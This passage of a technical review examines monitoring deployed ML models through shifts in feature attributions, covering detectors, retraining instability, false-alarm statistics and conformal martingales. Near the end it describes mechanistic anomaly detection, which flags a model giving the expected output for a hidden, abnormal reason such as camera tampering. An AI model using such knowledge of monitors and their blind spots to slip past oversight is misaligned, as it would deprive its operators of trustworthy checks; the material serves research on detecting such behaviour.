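The hᵢ are the activations, p_c is the predicted probability of class c and C is the number of classes. With ten classes, the second factor is 1.8 for a fully confident prediction and 0 when all classes are equally probable. An image therefore counts as familiar if its activations are large and the prediction is confident. Although GradNorm uses gradients, it is not an explanation monitor, because it does not attribute the prediction to individual features.

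On ImageNet, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 71.0% for the best score based on outputs and 81.7% for the Mahalanobis distance (the original version, which does not divide by length). It did not keep that lead in the benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, where it reached the leading group only once on the vision transformer, or four times if the researchers first filtered the activations. One possible reason is that GradNorm's first factor relies on foreign images producing smaller activations, which Müller and Hein show does not happen in every network.

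The second detector, *GAIA* (2023), is much closer to an explanation monitor. It uses the gradients that many attribution methods use to show which parts of an image mattered for the predicted class. For a familiar image, many of these gradients are exactly zero because many parts of the network's internal representation have no effect on the prediction. For an unfamiliar image, far fewer are zero, and the resulting explanation looks scattered. One version of the detector measures the share of non-zero gradients in each channel of each layer and combines the shares into one score. Another detects unusual average gradients.

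*GAIA* reports that, compared with earlier methods, its first version lowered the average FPR95 by 23.10% on CIFAR-10 and by 45.41% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Its second version beat GradNorm by 17.28% on ImageNet. These figures appear to be differences in percentage points, as similar figures are in Huang and colleagues' paper. In *GAIA*'s CIFAR-10 comparison, the original Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 29.0%, while GradNorm had 64.3%, worse than the 50.6% from using the classifier's confidence. So GradNorm's ranking depends heavily on the dataset.

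These results show that attributions can contain useful information about foreign images. But *GAIA* is not among the 22 scores in the 2025 benchmark, so it is unclear how it compares with the newer activation methods. It also scores one image at a time and never compares present explanations with past ones. An operator could build a simple explanation monitor for images by tracking the *GAIA* score over a window.

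### The four kinds of monitor side by side

| | Inputs | Predictions | Activations | Explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Data only | Model outputs | Inside of the network | Model structure, or the ability to run the model on altered inputs |
| Computing cost | Low for column tests, high for density models | Lowest | Low to moderate, since the network computes the activations anyway | Low for trees with recent algorithms, otherwise high |
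| Data types | Mainly tables; raw images are harder | Any | Any data a neural network can process | Mainly tables |
| Changes ignored, besides pure concept shift | Changes in correlation, if the test checks one column at a time | Changes that cancel out in the scores | Whatever the chosen layer does not represent | Features the model ignores |
| Can it name a cause? | Yes, the column that changed | No | Not directly, because activations have no labels | Yes, the feature whose effect on the scores changed |
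| Single case or window? | Window for tests, single case for density models | Both | Both | Window; *GAIA* judges single images |

The row on causes gives the best argument for explanation monitors. When an input monitor shows the bank that twelve columns have changed, an explanation monitor can show which of those changes affect the scores. However, earlier experiments showed that the feature with the largest change in attribution is often not the one that causes the errors.

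The row on ignored changes has no clear winner. Activations, like attributions, depend only on the input as long as the model is fixed, and the prediction depends only on the activations of the last hidden layer. So the ordering from before applies to them as well:

TV(inputs) ≥ TV(activations) ≥ TV(predictions)

Explanations lie between the same two limits as activations, but neither is always more informative than the other. Take the earlier model x₁ + x₂, whose two features swap ranges, and suppose a small network computes it with a single hidden unit that adds the features. The distribution of that unit's activation does not change, so an activation monitor detects nothing, even though the attributions shift completely. In another network, a hidden unit might respond to the number of credit cards an applicant holds but have zero weight in the output layer. If applicants start to hold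 more cards, the activations shift but the attributions stay the same.

Nobody appears to have run the experiments that would show which of these situations is more common. On tabular data, no published test compares an explanation monitor with an activation monitor. On images, *GAIA* did better than the Mahalanobis distance, but only for single images and only against the version that does not divide by length. A fair test would train one neural network on tabular data, give all four monitors the same windows, and set their thresholds so that they raise false alarms equally often. The few direct comparisons of activations with attributions come from language models.

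## Can explanations show that the model itself has changed?

The bank might retrain its loan model on newer data, or buy its scores from a vendor that replaces the model without notice. If attributions then differ from last month's, the cause could be the new applicants or the new model. To separate the two, the bank can hold the applicants constant:

1. Choose a few hundred past applications as a *probe set*, and keep it fixed.
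2. Explain the current version's score for each application, and store the scores and attributions.
3. After each update, explain the new version's scores for the same applications, with the same method, background data and settings. If the vendor might replace the model silently, do this every week.
4. Compare the old and new attributions case by case.

The last step is more sensitive than comparing distributions. Suppose one applicant's attribution for debt goes from +5 to −5 and another's goes from −5 to +5. The distribution stays the same, but both attributions have changed by 10 points.

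This test keeps the inputs fixed and varies the model, so any difference in the explanations comes from the model or from randomness in the explanation software. With a fixed model, by contrast, explanations can shift only if the inputs do. The test also doesn't require knowing the true outcomes.

The bank should first compare the scores themselves, which takes less work and also reveals a change that attributions miss. If the new version adds 2 points to every score, the average also rises by 2 points and all attributions stay the same.

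Attributions can reveal a change that the scores on the probe set don't, because the software that computes them also runs the model on altered applications. Two versions of the model can give every real application the same score but score the altered ones differently.

### Measuring the difference between two versions

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract one version's attributions from the other's:

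Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

A is the old version, B is the new one and x is an input. Their attributions are simpler than Shapley values. They replace one feature with its typical value from the training data and record how far the score for a chosen class falls. They then summarise the differences in several ways, including these:

| Measure | What it captures |
| --- | --- |
| Magnitude | Sum of the absolute changes in attribution, averaged over cases |
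| Overlap | Features in both top tens, divided by features in either |
| Divergence | How differently the two versions divide the total attribution among the features |
| Coupling | Correlation, across cases, between the size of the change in attributions and the size of the change in score |

Hemmat and Fatemi tried 45 updates: three changes of settings for each of five kinds of model, on each of three small datasets. Making the trees in a boosted-tree model deeper gave the largest divergence, 0.357. Changing how a support vector machine measures the similarity between cases gave the highest coupling, 0.998. Five updates did not change the attributions at all, which the researchers count as a successful check on "cosmetic" changes.

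Those five are a weak check, because the two versions were almost certainly the same function. In three of them, the update changed only how a nearest-neighbour model looks up similar training cases. In another, the update changed the number of features a random forest considers at each split from √13 to log₂ 13, which both round down to 3.

The magnitudes also depend on how the models express their scores. For models that output probabilities, the score is the logarithm of the odds, with a tiny constant (10⁻⁹) added to avoid division by zero. If all five of a case's nearest neighbours belong to the predicted class, the score is 20.7. If nine out of ten do, it is 2.2. One neighbour from another class can move the score by more than 18 points. This probably helps explain why going from five neighbours to ten gave the largest magnitude on two of the three datasets.

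Coupling has the opposite weakness, since a correlation can be high even when all the changes are tiny. One of the highest values, 0.956, comes from a support vector machine whose only change was of a type the paper elsewhere calls cosmetic.

Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as risky if coupling is below 0.2 and either the magnitude is at least medium or the divergence is above 0.15. They present these thresholds as defaults for small tables, not as universal rules. But they used a single random seed, so their results can't show how much attributions would change from training the same model twice.

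### Following explanations during training

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, applies the same idea to small language models that classify text. The models had general training and then received five rounds of further training on a specific task. After each round, Dhayalkar computed how much each word mattered for the same 500 texts and compared the result with the previous round:

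drift = 1 − rank correlation of the two sets of attributions

If two neighbouring features in a ranking of five swap places, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the drift is 0.1. Reversing the whole ranking gives a drift of 2. Like Google's comparison, the measure ignores the sign of attributions.

The "stabilization point" is the first round from which drift, averaged over two consecutive values, is no higher than the run's median. It came at round 3 in every run, across two models, two tasks and three seeds. Accuracy at that point was within two percentage points of its peak.

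The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Five rounds give four drift values, one for each round after the first. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The median is 0.25. The first two values average 0.4, and the second and third average 0.25, which equals the median, so the stabilization point is round 3. Any four steadily falling values give the same result, whether or not the model's reasoning has settled.

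In a second, more informative experiment, Dhayalkar used a marker word that gave away the correct answer, adding it to 80% of the training texts but none of the validation texts. The marker's share of the total attribution peaked near round 3, while validation accuracy stayed fairly high. Researchers can therefore use attributions to detect a model's growing reliance on a shortcut, at least when they know which word to watch.

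The shortcut also showed up in accuracy, which peaked 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than in the runs without markers. An operator without such runs for comparison wouldn't know it was lower.

### Same decisions, different explanations

Attributions can change a great deal when no decision does. Suppose the bank stores each applicant's debt in two columns, x₁ and x₂, which come from different databases and are always equal. Three training runs might produce three different models:

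f = x₁, g = x₂ and h = (x₁ + x₂) / 2

All three give every applicant the same score. For an applicant whose debt is 2 units above average, the attributions are:

| Model | Interventional: x₁ | Interventional: x₂ | Conditional: x₁ | Conditional: x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| h | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If retraining turns f into g, the interventional attributions change by 4 units in total, twice the distance between the applicant's score and the average. The conditional attributions don't change, because each column determines the other, so the two always split the credit equally.

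Conditional attributions would spare the bank a pointless alert, but they hide a difference that could matter later. If the first database fails and records zero for everyone, f gives all applicants the same score, while g's scores don't change. Interventional attributions show which database each version depends on. A change in them therefore reflects a real change in the model, though it may matter only in situations that haven't occurred yet.

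### How much do explanations vary when nothing important has changed?

Columns in real data are rarely identical, but many are nearly so. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can match the model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair. Their argument is that if two training runs produce models that order the same pair of features differently, a ranking that stays the same must contradict one of them.

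They also measured how often this happens by training 50 boosted-tree models on the same breast cancer data with different random seeds and explaining them on the same test cases. Of the 435 pairs of features, 23% changed order more than 10% of the time. In a similar test with a different split of the data for each seed, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order 48% of the time.

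Neural networks varied more than boosted trees. With a different split for each seed, 87% of pairs were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Most of the neural networks' instability came from the networks themselves, not the SHAP software. When Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times with different background samples, only 11% of pairs were unstable, or 4% with larger samples.

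In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one pair of correlated features that changed order more than 10% of the time. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more, partly because having more features creates more pairs.

Correlated features cause instability only if they are also about equally important. In data from LendingClub, an applicant's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much, and their order never became unstable. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, by contrast, 43% of rejected applicants had a main reason for rejection that varied across 25 retrained models.

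Differences can also build up over many updates. In another simulation, Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times and added a little noise to the data each time. The rank correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.18 by the 31st round, then recovered to 0.42 by the last. (The noise accumulated, so retraining alone didn't cause the whole fall.)

An alert after an update therefore means little without a baseline. The bank could train several copies of the old version with different seeds and measure how far their attributions differ from one another. The bank has evidence of an unusual change only if the new version's attributions differ from those of the copies by more than that.

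Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 copies, which makes rankings more stable. With 25 copies, the two tumour measurements still swapped ranks 30% of the time. The average also doesn't describe any single model, so it can't replace the attributions of the version the bank uses.

A bank that buys its scores from a vendor can't train copies of the model, but it can at least explain the same version twice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show why this is necessary. They explained the same predictions of the same neural network five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background rows. On a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. On two smaller datasets, it stayed the same in 96% to 97% of runs.

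Using the same background rows for both versions removes one source of this noise, but some may remain because Hwang and colleagues found that the seed setting didn't control how the software samples combinations of features. Exact methods for tree models don't have this problem. In Hwang and colleagues' main comparison, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the software did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

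Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a standard score for this kind of variation:

reliability = 1 / (1 + drift)

For model updates, drift is the distance between the explanations from two stages of training or two random seeds. A drift of 0 gives a perfect reliability of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5.

But their measurements are hard to trust. On one dataset, SHAP has a drift of −0.29, although a distance can't be negative. On the other two, SHAP's drift (0.84 and 0.56) is larger than that of randomly generated explanations (0.60 and 0.44). Sengupta and colleagues point out that a method that always returns the same numbers gets a perfect score without explaining anything, so stability doesn't prove that an explanation is good.

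### When the model changes and the explanation doesn't

An applicant's attributions can also stay the same while the model starts to treat that applicant differently. Suppose the risk score depends only on debt, and five levels of debt are equally common:

| Debt | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version's score | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| New version's score | 5 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

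Both versions have an average score of 15, so an applicant with $30,000 of debt gets an attribution of +5 from each. Paying off $10,000 lowers this applicant's score by 5 points under the old version and raises it by 5 under the new one.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. If the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, any attribution for one feature of one case can occur together with any response of the score to small changes in that feature. The theorem covers every method that treats features separately when the model does and whose attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these conditions.

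The theorem is about explaining a single case, and comparing explanations across a probe set can detect more changes. In the example, an applicant with $20,000 of debt has an attribution of 0 under the old version and +10 under the new one, so including this applicant in the probe set would reveal the change. Attributions add up to the score minus the average, so if every attribution for every probe case is unchanged, the scores of those cases can only have shifted by the same amount. This guarantee doesn't cover applicants outside the probe set or monitors that compare only rankings or averages.

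Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets and explained 20 test cases per network. They then used the attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responds noticeably to small changes in the feature.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing. Simpler methods such as LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

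They recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. The bank could do this with both versions, for example by raising and lowering each probe applicant's debt in small steps. This would immediately show that the two versions respond to debt in opposite ways, though it wouldn't neatly assign each feature a share of the output.

### Do the top features really drive the scores?

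Ozechi tested this on the card-fraud data described earlier, where the ranking of features stayed fairly similar from one period to the next. For each transaction, he replaced the values of the five features with the highest attributions with their training-period medians and measured how much the detector's score changed. A larger change means higher *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output.

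The original detector's score changed by 3.5% on average in the first period and 3.2% in the last, a relative decline of 9%. Ozechi concludes that explanations can become less faithful even when their structure looks stable. But later transactions may have been closer to the training medians, which would have reduced the effect of replacing any five features. The detector's performance also fell much further over the same periods, so the loss of faithfulness was not the only visible sign of a problem.

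The experiment also tested whether old explanations still apply after an update. Ozechi retrained the detector on all the data up to each period and replaced the features that the *old* detector's explanations ranked highest. The table shows the average change in the new detector's score:

| Features replaced | Change in the new detector's score |
| --- | --- |
| Top five according to the new detector's explanations | 3.6% to 4.1% |
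| Top five according to the old detector's explanations | 2.7% to 3.0% |
| Five random features | About 0.2% |

The old explanations still picked out features that mattered. They were 72% to 77% as effective as the new ones, and this share didn't fall as the data drifted further. But anyone who has to justify an individual decision should recompute explanations after every update, as Ozechi recommends.

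Even a fresh explanation may not reveal a fault that nobody is looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading cues in training data and confirmed that the trained models relied on them. They then tested whether three types of explanation, including feature attribution, would show this reliance to a user who didn't know what the cue was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that aren't plainly visible, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes highlighted a cue that the model didn't use.

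In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and concludes in its subtitle that some "may be effective". Dhayalkar's later test with marker words doesn't settle the disagreement because the cue was known in advance.

Comparing versions makes the search somewhat easier, because the bank only has to examine features whose attributions changed. But the comparison won't reveal faults that the new version shares with the old one, such as relying equally on a misleading cue.

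## How often do explanation monitors raise false alarms?

The term "false alarm" can mean two things. In a *no-change alarm*, this month's applicants come from the same population as last year's, and the monitor reacts to chance differences between the two samples. In a *harmless-change alarm*, the applicants are different, but the model's scores are as accurate as before. More data helps distinguish chance differences from real changes, but it makes harmless-change alarms more frequent because the monitor can detect smaller changes.

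Studies of explanation monitors rarely report how often the monitors raise alarms when the data hasn't shifted or when the change is harmless. Mougan and colleagues give AUCs and correlations for their detector but don't say how high an AUC should trigger an alarm, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate. Zafar and colleagues didn't test on unshifted data. Taly and Sato explain how harmless changes cause alarms but not how often they do.

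An exception comes from models that classify graphs, which are networks of connected items. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, used simulated graphs and real Bitcoin transactions, where the task was to recognise illicit payments from the transactions around them. Their explanations give each connection a number for its importance. One monitor tracks how much importance remains on the types of connection that mattered most in the reference data. Another tracks how the importance is divided among all types. The table shows how many runs had an alarm:

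| What happened | Amount of importance | Division of importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless change (simulated) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| No change (Bitcoin data) | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Harmful rise in background connections (simulated) | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

(The second monitor had a tuned threshold in the simulations and a default one on the Bitcoin data.)

The first monitor raised no false alarms, but it also missed the harmful change in every run. When the researchers introduced a gradual change into the Bitcoin data, however, the monitor raised an alarm in all 15 runs, typically 27 steps before the model's errors rose.

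These samples are small, so the true rates are uncertain. No alarms in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% per run, and 3 in 15 is compatible with a rate from 4% to 48%. But each simulated run had 85 monitored batches, so even 10% per run would mean only about one false alarm in 850 batches, or one every 16 years with weekly batches.

Explanations seem to do better at the default threshold, where a monitor that only counted each item's connections raised an alarm in 87% of the harmless-change runs. But when Szandala and Raczkowski set each monitor's threshold just high enough to avoid alarms on the harmless change, the connection counts gave 8 steps of warning before harm and the explanations gave only 3.

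### Alarms when nothing has changed

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm, on average, in one of every 20 windows where nothing has changed. If the bank tests the attributions of 30 independent features separately at this level, the chance that no test raises an alarm is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so the monitor raises at least one false alarm in 79% of such windows. The figure is lower when the features are correlated.

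Combining several monitors also raises the false alarm rate. If four independent signals each have a 5% false alarm rate, and any one of them can trigger an alert, the combined rate is 19%. Repeating a test raises the risk too. A single test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Many tools use a fixed cut-off instead of a significance level. Amazon's tool sends an alert when NDCG falls below 0.90, and Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* gives a default of 0.3 for changes in each input. Neither cut-off has a known error rate, because the rate depends on the model, the data and the size of the window. One of Google's distance measures is the largest change in any category's share, so a category would have to grow from 10% to more than 40% of applications to exceed 0.3. With thousands of applications, chance almost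 never produces such a large change, but the monitor also misses large real changes that stay below the cut-off.

With small windows, a fixed cut-off can have the opposite problem. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no change. One of the monitors was the *population stability index* (PSI), a popular measure in credit scoring. It divides a feature's values into bins and adds up a term for each:

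PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

A common rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2. Another monitor was a classifier two-sample test that raised an alarm at an AUC of 0.6 or more. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30:

| Monitor | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSI above 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
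| Classifier AUC of at least 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With ten bins and a large reference set, the PSI of an unchanged feature averages roughly 9 divided by the number of new cases. For 50 cases that is 0.18, so noise often pushes at least one of 14 features above 0.2. Singh's monitors compared inputs, but the same problem arises with attributions. The second monitor is the same kind of test as the Explanation Shift Detector.

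Sampled attributions can cause false alarms too, as in the earlier example with 1,000 feature orderings for the reference data and only 100 for the new data. Suppose the attributions for debt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 1 point with 1,000 orderings and about 3.2 points with 100. Even if the two populations are identical, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between their estimated attributions is then about 0.036. With 500 cases on each side, the threshold for an alarm at the 5% level is 0.086, so the test would usually raise no alarm. With 50,000 on each side, the threshold is only 0.009, so the test would raise a false alarm almost every time.

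### Alarms about harmless changes

A very small real change can also produce a gap of 0.009. If the attributions for debt are normally distributed, their average has to shift by only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. With 500 cases, it has to shift by about a fifth of a standard deviation to raise an alarm. When nothing has changed, the alarm rate is 5% with either number of cases. But no two months' applicants come from exactly the same population, so a monitor with enough data will raise an alarm every month.

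Seasonal changes are a common cause of false alarms. If many students apply to a bank for loans each September, the attributions for age and income shift then too. A monitor that compares every month with the yearly average will raise an alarm each September, even if the model scores students accurately. The bank can compare September with the previous September instead, but it then has only about a twelfth as many reference cases.

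False alarms also arise when changes in attributions cancel out in the scores, as when two features swap ranges. If the model is still accurate, the alarm is a harmless-change alarm, though it may deserve attention for the reasons given earlier.

### What share of alarms is real?

Harmful changes are probably rare, so even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose the bank runs 200 models and checks each one weekly, which makes about 10,000 windows a year. One window in 100 contains a harmful change. The monitor detects 90% of those and raises an alarm in 5% of the others:

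| | Windows | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful change | 100 | 90 |
| No harmful change | 9,900 | 495 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real. The bank would get about 11 alarms a week, and fewer than two of them would be real. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of real alarms to 48%, if the monitor still detected 90% of the harmful changes.

The 5% false alarm rate is too low if harmless changes are common. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,900 windows contain a harmless change, and the monitor detects these as reliably as harmful ones. It then raises 900 alarms for harmless changes and 445 when nothing has changed, so only 6% of alarms are for harmful changes. A perfect statistical threshold would remove the 445, but that would raise the share to only 9%.

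### Choosing a threshold with a known error rate

For a classifier trained on attributions, a *permutation test* shows how high an AUC chance alone can produce:

1. Train the detector and compute its AUC as usual.
2. Pool the old and new attributions, shuffle the labels "old" and "new", and repeat the training and testing.
3. Do this 999 times.
4. Raise an alarm if the real AUC is among the 50 highest of the 1,000 values.

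If nothing has changed, the real labels are no different from shuffled ones, so the false alarm rate is 5%. The bank only has to retrain the detector for each shuffle, which is fast for logistic regression, and can reuse the attributions. The test also corrects for a detector that has memorised some of its test cases, because memorisation raises the shuffled AUCs as well. The test assumes that the cases are independent, so if some customers apply several times a month, the bank should keep each customer's applications together when it shuffles.

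This approach uses one test for all features. If the bank prefers a separate test for each feature, it can use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 features, each test uses a significance level of 0.17% instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm in a window is at most 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. With 500 cases in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.086 to 0.119.

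Singh writes that this correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list the same counts with and without it. Without correction, fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise at least one false alarm on about 15 of 30 days, but Singh's supposedly uncorrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised alarms on fewer than one. The software may have applied a correction both times, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the correction achieves.

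The bank can also set the threshold by running the monitor on past windows in which the model turned out to be accurate. It then raises an alarm only if a new window scores higher than all of them. With 19 past windows, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20 if the new window is no different in kind from them. With 12 monthly windows, the chance is 1 in 13. Reducing it to 1 in 100 takes 99 windows, which is more than eight years of monthly data.

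Unlike a permutation test, this method accounts for harmless changes if similar ones happened in the past. But the threshold may not work on other data. Szandala and Raczkowski combined their two monitors and chose a threshold that gave no alarms in 20 runs with harmless changes. The combined monitor then raised one alarm in ten further runs, and two in 15 runs on unchanged Bitcoin data.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

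A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so it can cover a year of weekly tests but not a monitor that runs indefinitely. *Conformal test martingales* solve this problem. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a series of bets by someone who starts with $1.

Each new case gets a score for how strange it is, and a p-value p, which is roughly the share of cases that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The bettor multiplies the money by

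1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on strange cases, +1 for a bet on unusually ordinary ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so no strategy makes money on average. But if new cases keep having p-values around 0.1, the $1 grows to more than $100 after 14 cases.

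The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches c times the starting amount. If nothing has changed, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most 1/c, however often the operator checks. With c = 100, that probability is at most 1%.

An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can use a less strict version, which guarantees only a minimum average number of cases before a false alarm. Prinster and colleagues set this minimum to 20,000 in one comparison. For a bank with 10,000 applications a month, that would allow a false alarm about every two months on average.

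Both versions could run on explanations. An applicant's strangeness could be measured as the distance from their attributions to the nearest ones in a separate part of the reference data. Prinster and colleagues already run a martingale of this kind on inputs. The guarantee holds for any score the operator chooses, as long as new cases are interchangeable with old ones when nothing has changed. No published study seems to have tried this with attributions, and it would limit only the alarms raised when nothing has changed.

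In an experiment with medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues used a model that gave each person a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They changed the mix of people so that the ranges contained the true value more often, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm.

### Testing for harm instead of change

WATCH adapts to such changes by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Its strangeness score is the size of the model's error, so it requires true outcomes. On average over 200 repetitions, it raised no alarm about the medical data. When the researchers slightly brightened some of the photographs in an image dataset, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH didn't. When they brightened more of them, and more strongly, WATCH raised one too.

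The 1/c limit then holds only if the weights are accurate. An alarm can mean that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed (concept shift), or that the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, helps distinguish these two causes. If it detects no change, the likely cause is concept shift.

An earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas tests directly whether the model's error rate has become too high. Prinster and colleagues compared it with the martingales on three datasets with a concept shift, allowing each method at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The martingales needed 115 to 192 cases on average to detect the shift, and the direct test needed 475 to 813. With the less strict guarantee, the difference was much smaller, and on one dataset the two were equally fast.

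*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* also limits the false alarm rate, but needs fewer true outcomes. It tracks the average error over all steps since deployment and raises an alarm if this is too far above the original level. An average over such a long period reacts slowly. If the error rate is 10% for two years and then doubles to 20%, the average after three more months is only 11.1%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm would come more than six months after the change, even if the error were measured exactly.

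These methods track errors, so they gain little from explanations. Two other methods don't need new outcomes. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the first one's errors, and monitor its estimates instead of the true errors. The second model could use attributions as inputs, and might learn, for example, that scores based almost entirely on debt are often wrong. But it learns from past errors, and in the earlier XOR example the first model made none in training. Its attributions also never changed, so the estimated error would stay at zero while every prediction was wrong.

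The other test, by Nguyen and colleagues, raises an alarm if alternative models disagree with the deployed one unusually often. They prove that, given enough data, the false alarm rate can stay close to a level the operator chooses when a change in the inputs is harmless by their definition. The permutation test offers no such guarantee for harmless changes. The bank could compare the models' attributions instead of their predictions, but that would probably make the test worse. Retrained models often attribute the same scores to different features, so disagreement would be common from the start.

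### Do teams stop responding to alarms?

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. In the example with 585 alarms a year, spending half a day on each would take an analyst about 290 working days, which is more than a full-time job. The bank's analysts may well start to skip some.

There is little direct evidence that engineers ignore model monitors that raise too many alarms. Singh writes that they begin to ignore or disable such monitors, but measured only the alarms, not how engineers responded. Zafar and colleagues mention alert fatigue as a risk of their framework, also without data from teams. Taly and Sato report that an engineer at Google quickly retrained the model in response to the 2019 alert, but not how many other alerts the team received that year or how many it ignored.

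## Does the method carry over to language models?

Explanation monitors for loan applications rely on every form having the same columns. Suppose the bank also asks applicants to describe their finances in a letter, and a language model reads each letter and answers whether the applicant is likely to default. Software can still compute an attribution for each word, which measures how much the word raised or lowered the predicted risk. But an 80-word letter gets 80 attributions and a 300-word letter gets 300. The 17th might belong to "salary" in one letter and to "the" in the next, so the bank can't compare attributions by position.

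The bank could give each word in the dictionary its own column instead. But most words would be missing from most letters, and a word doesn't always have the same effect. "Lost" raises the risk in "I lost my job" and may lower it in "I have never lost a job". If applicants begin to write "laid off" instead of "lost my job", the attributions of several words change even if the model treats both phrases alike, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

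Long answers add to the problem. If the model reads a 300-word letter and writes a 200-word assessment instead of a yes or no, each word of the assessment has its own attribution for each word of the letter, which makes 60,000 numbers. Each word of the assessment also depends on the words before it, which adds 19,900 more.

These difficulties matter less if the texts stay the same. Dhayalkar could follow attributions from one round of training to the next because the 500 texts didn't change, so every word had a counterpart. The bank could use a probe set of old letters to compare two versions of its model in the same way. But to compare this year's letters with last year's, it needs to describe every decision using the same columns, whatever the letter contains. Those columns could come from the model's internal components, or from the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

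### The right answer for the wrong reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging outputs that a model seems to have produced by an unusual internal process. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows but doesn't report.

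In Christiano's example, a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. The model predicts that the diamond will still be visible in an hour. Normally, it predicts this because the diamond will still be there. But a thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the model would then make the same prediction for a different reason. Christiano proposes to find out why the model predicts a visible diamond in a set of trusted cases, then check whether the same explanation holds in a new case.

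This is not the same as looking for unusual inputs. A model can process an odd input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in an odd way. Christiano asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the normal reasons. Here f is some property of the model's output, x* is the new input and E[f] is the average over the trusted cases. Shapley values divide up the same kind of difference, but among input features instead of reasons.

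One of his examples for language models is a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one or because it judged that the character wouldn't know, and the text would be the same in both cases.

The difficulty is defining a "normal reason" precisely enough to compute it. One ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" at ARC. Experiments have to use rougher substitutes, such as statistics about the model's internal components.

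### Attribution patching

Language models contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from one word to another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models in the main experiment below, each have 32 layers with 32 heads per layer, for a total of 1,024 heads per model. This number doesn't depend on the length of the text.

A direct way to measure a head's contribution is to replace its activations with their average over many texts, run the model again, and see how the answer changes. For a yes-or-no question, the measure is the change in the gap between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No". But doing this for every head takes 1,024 extra runs per text.

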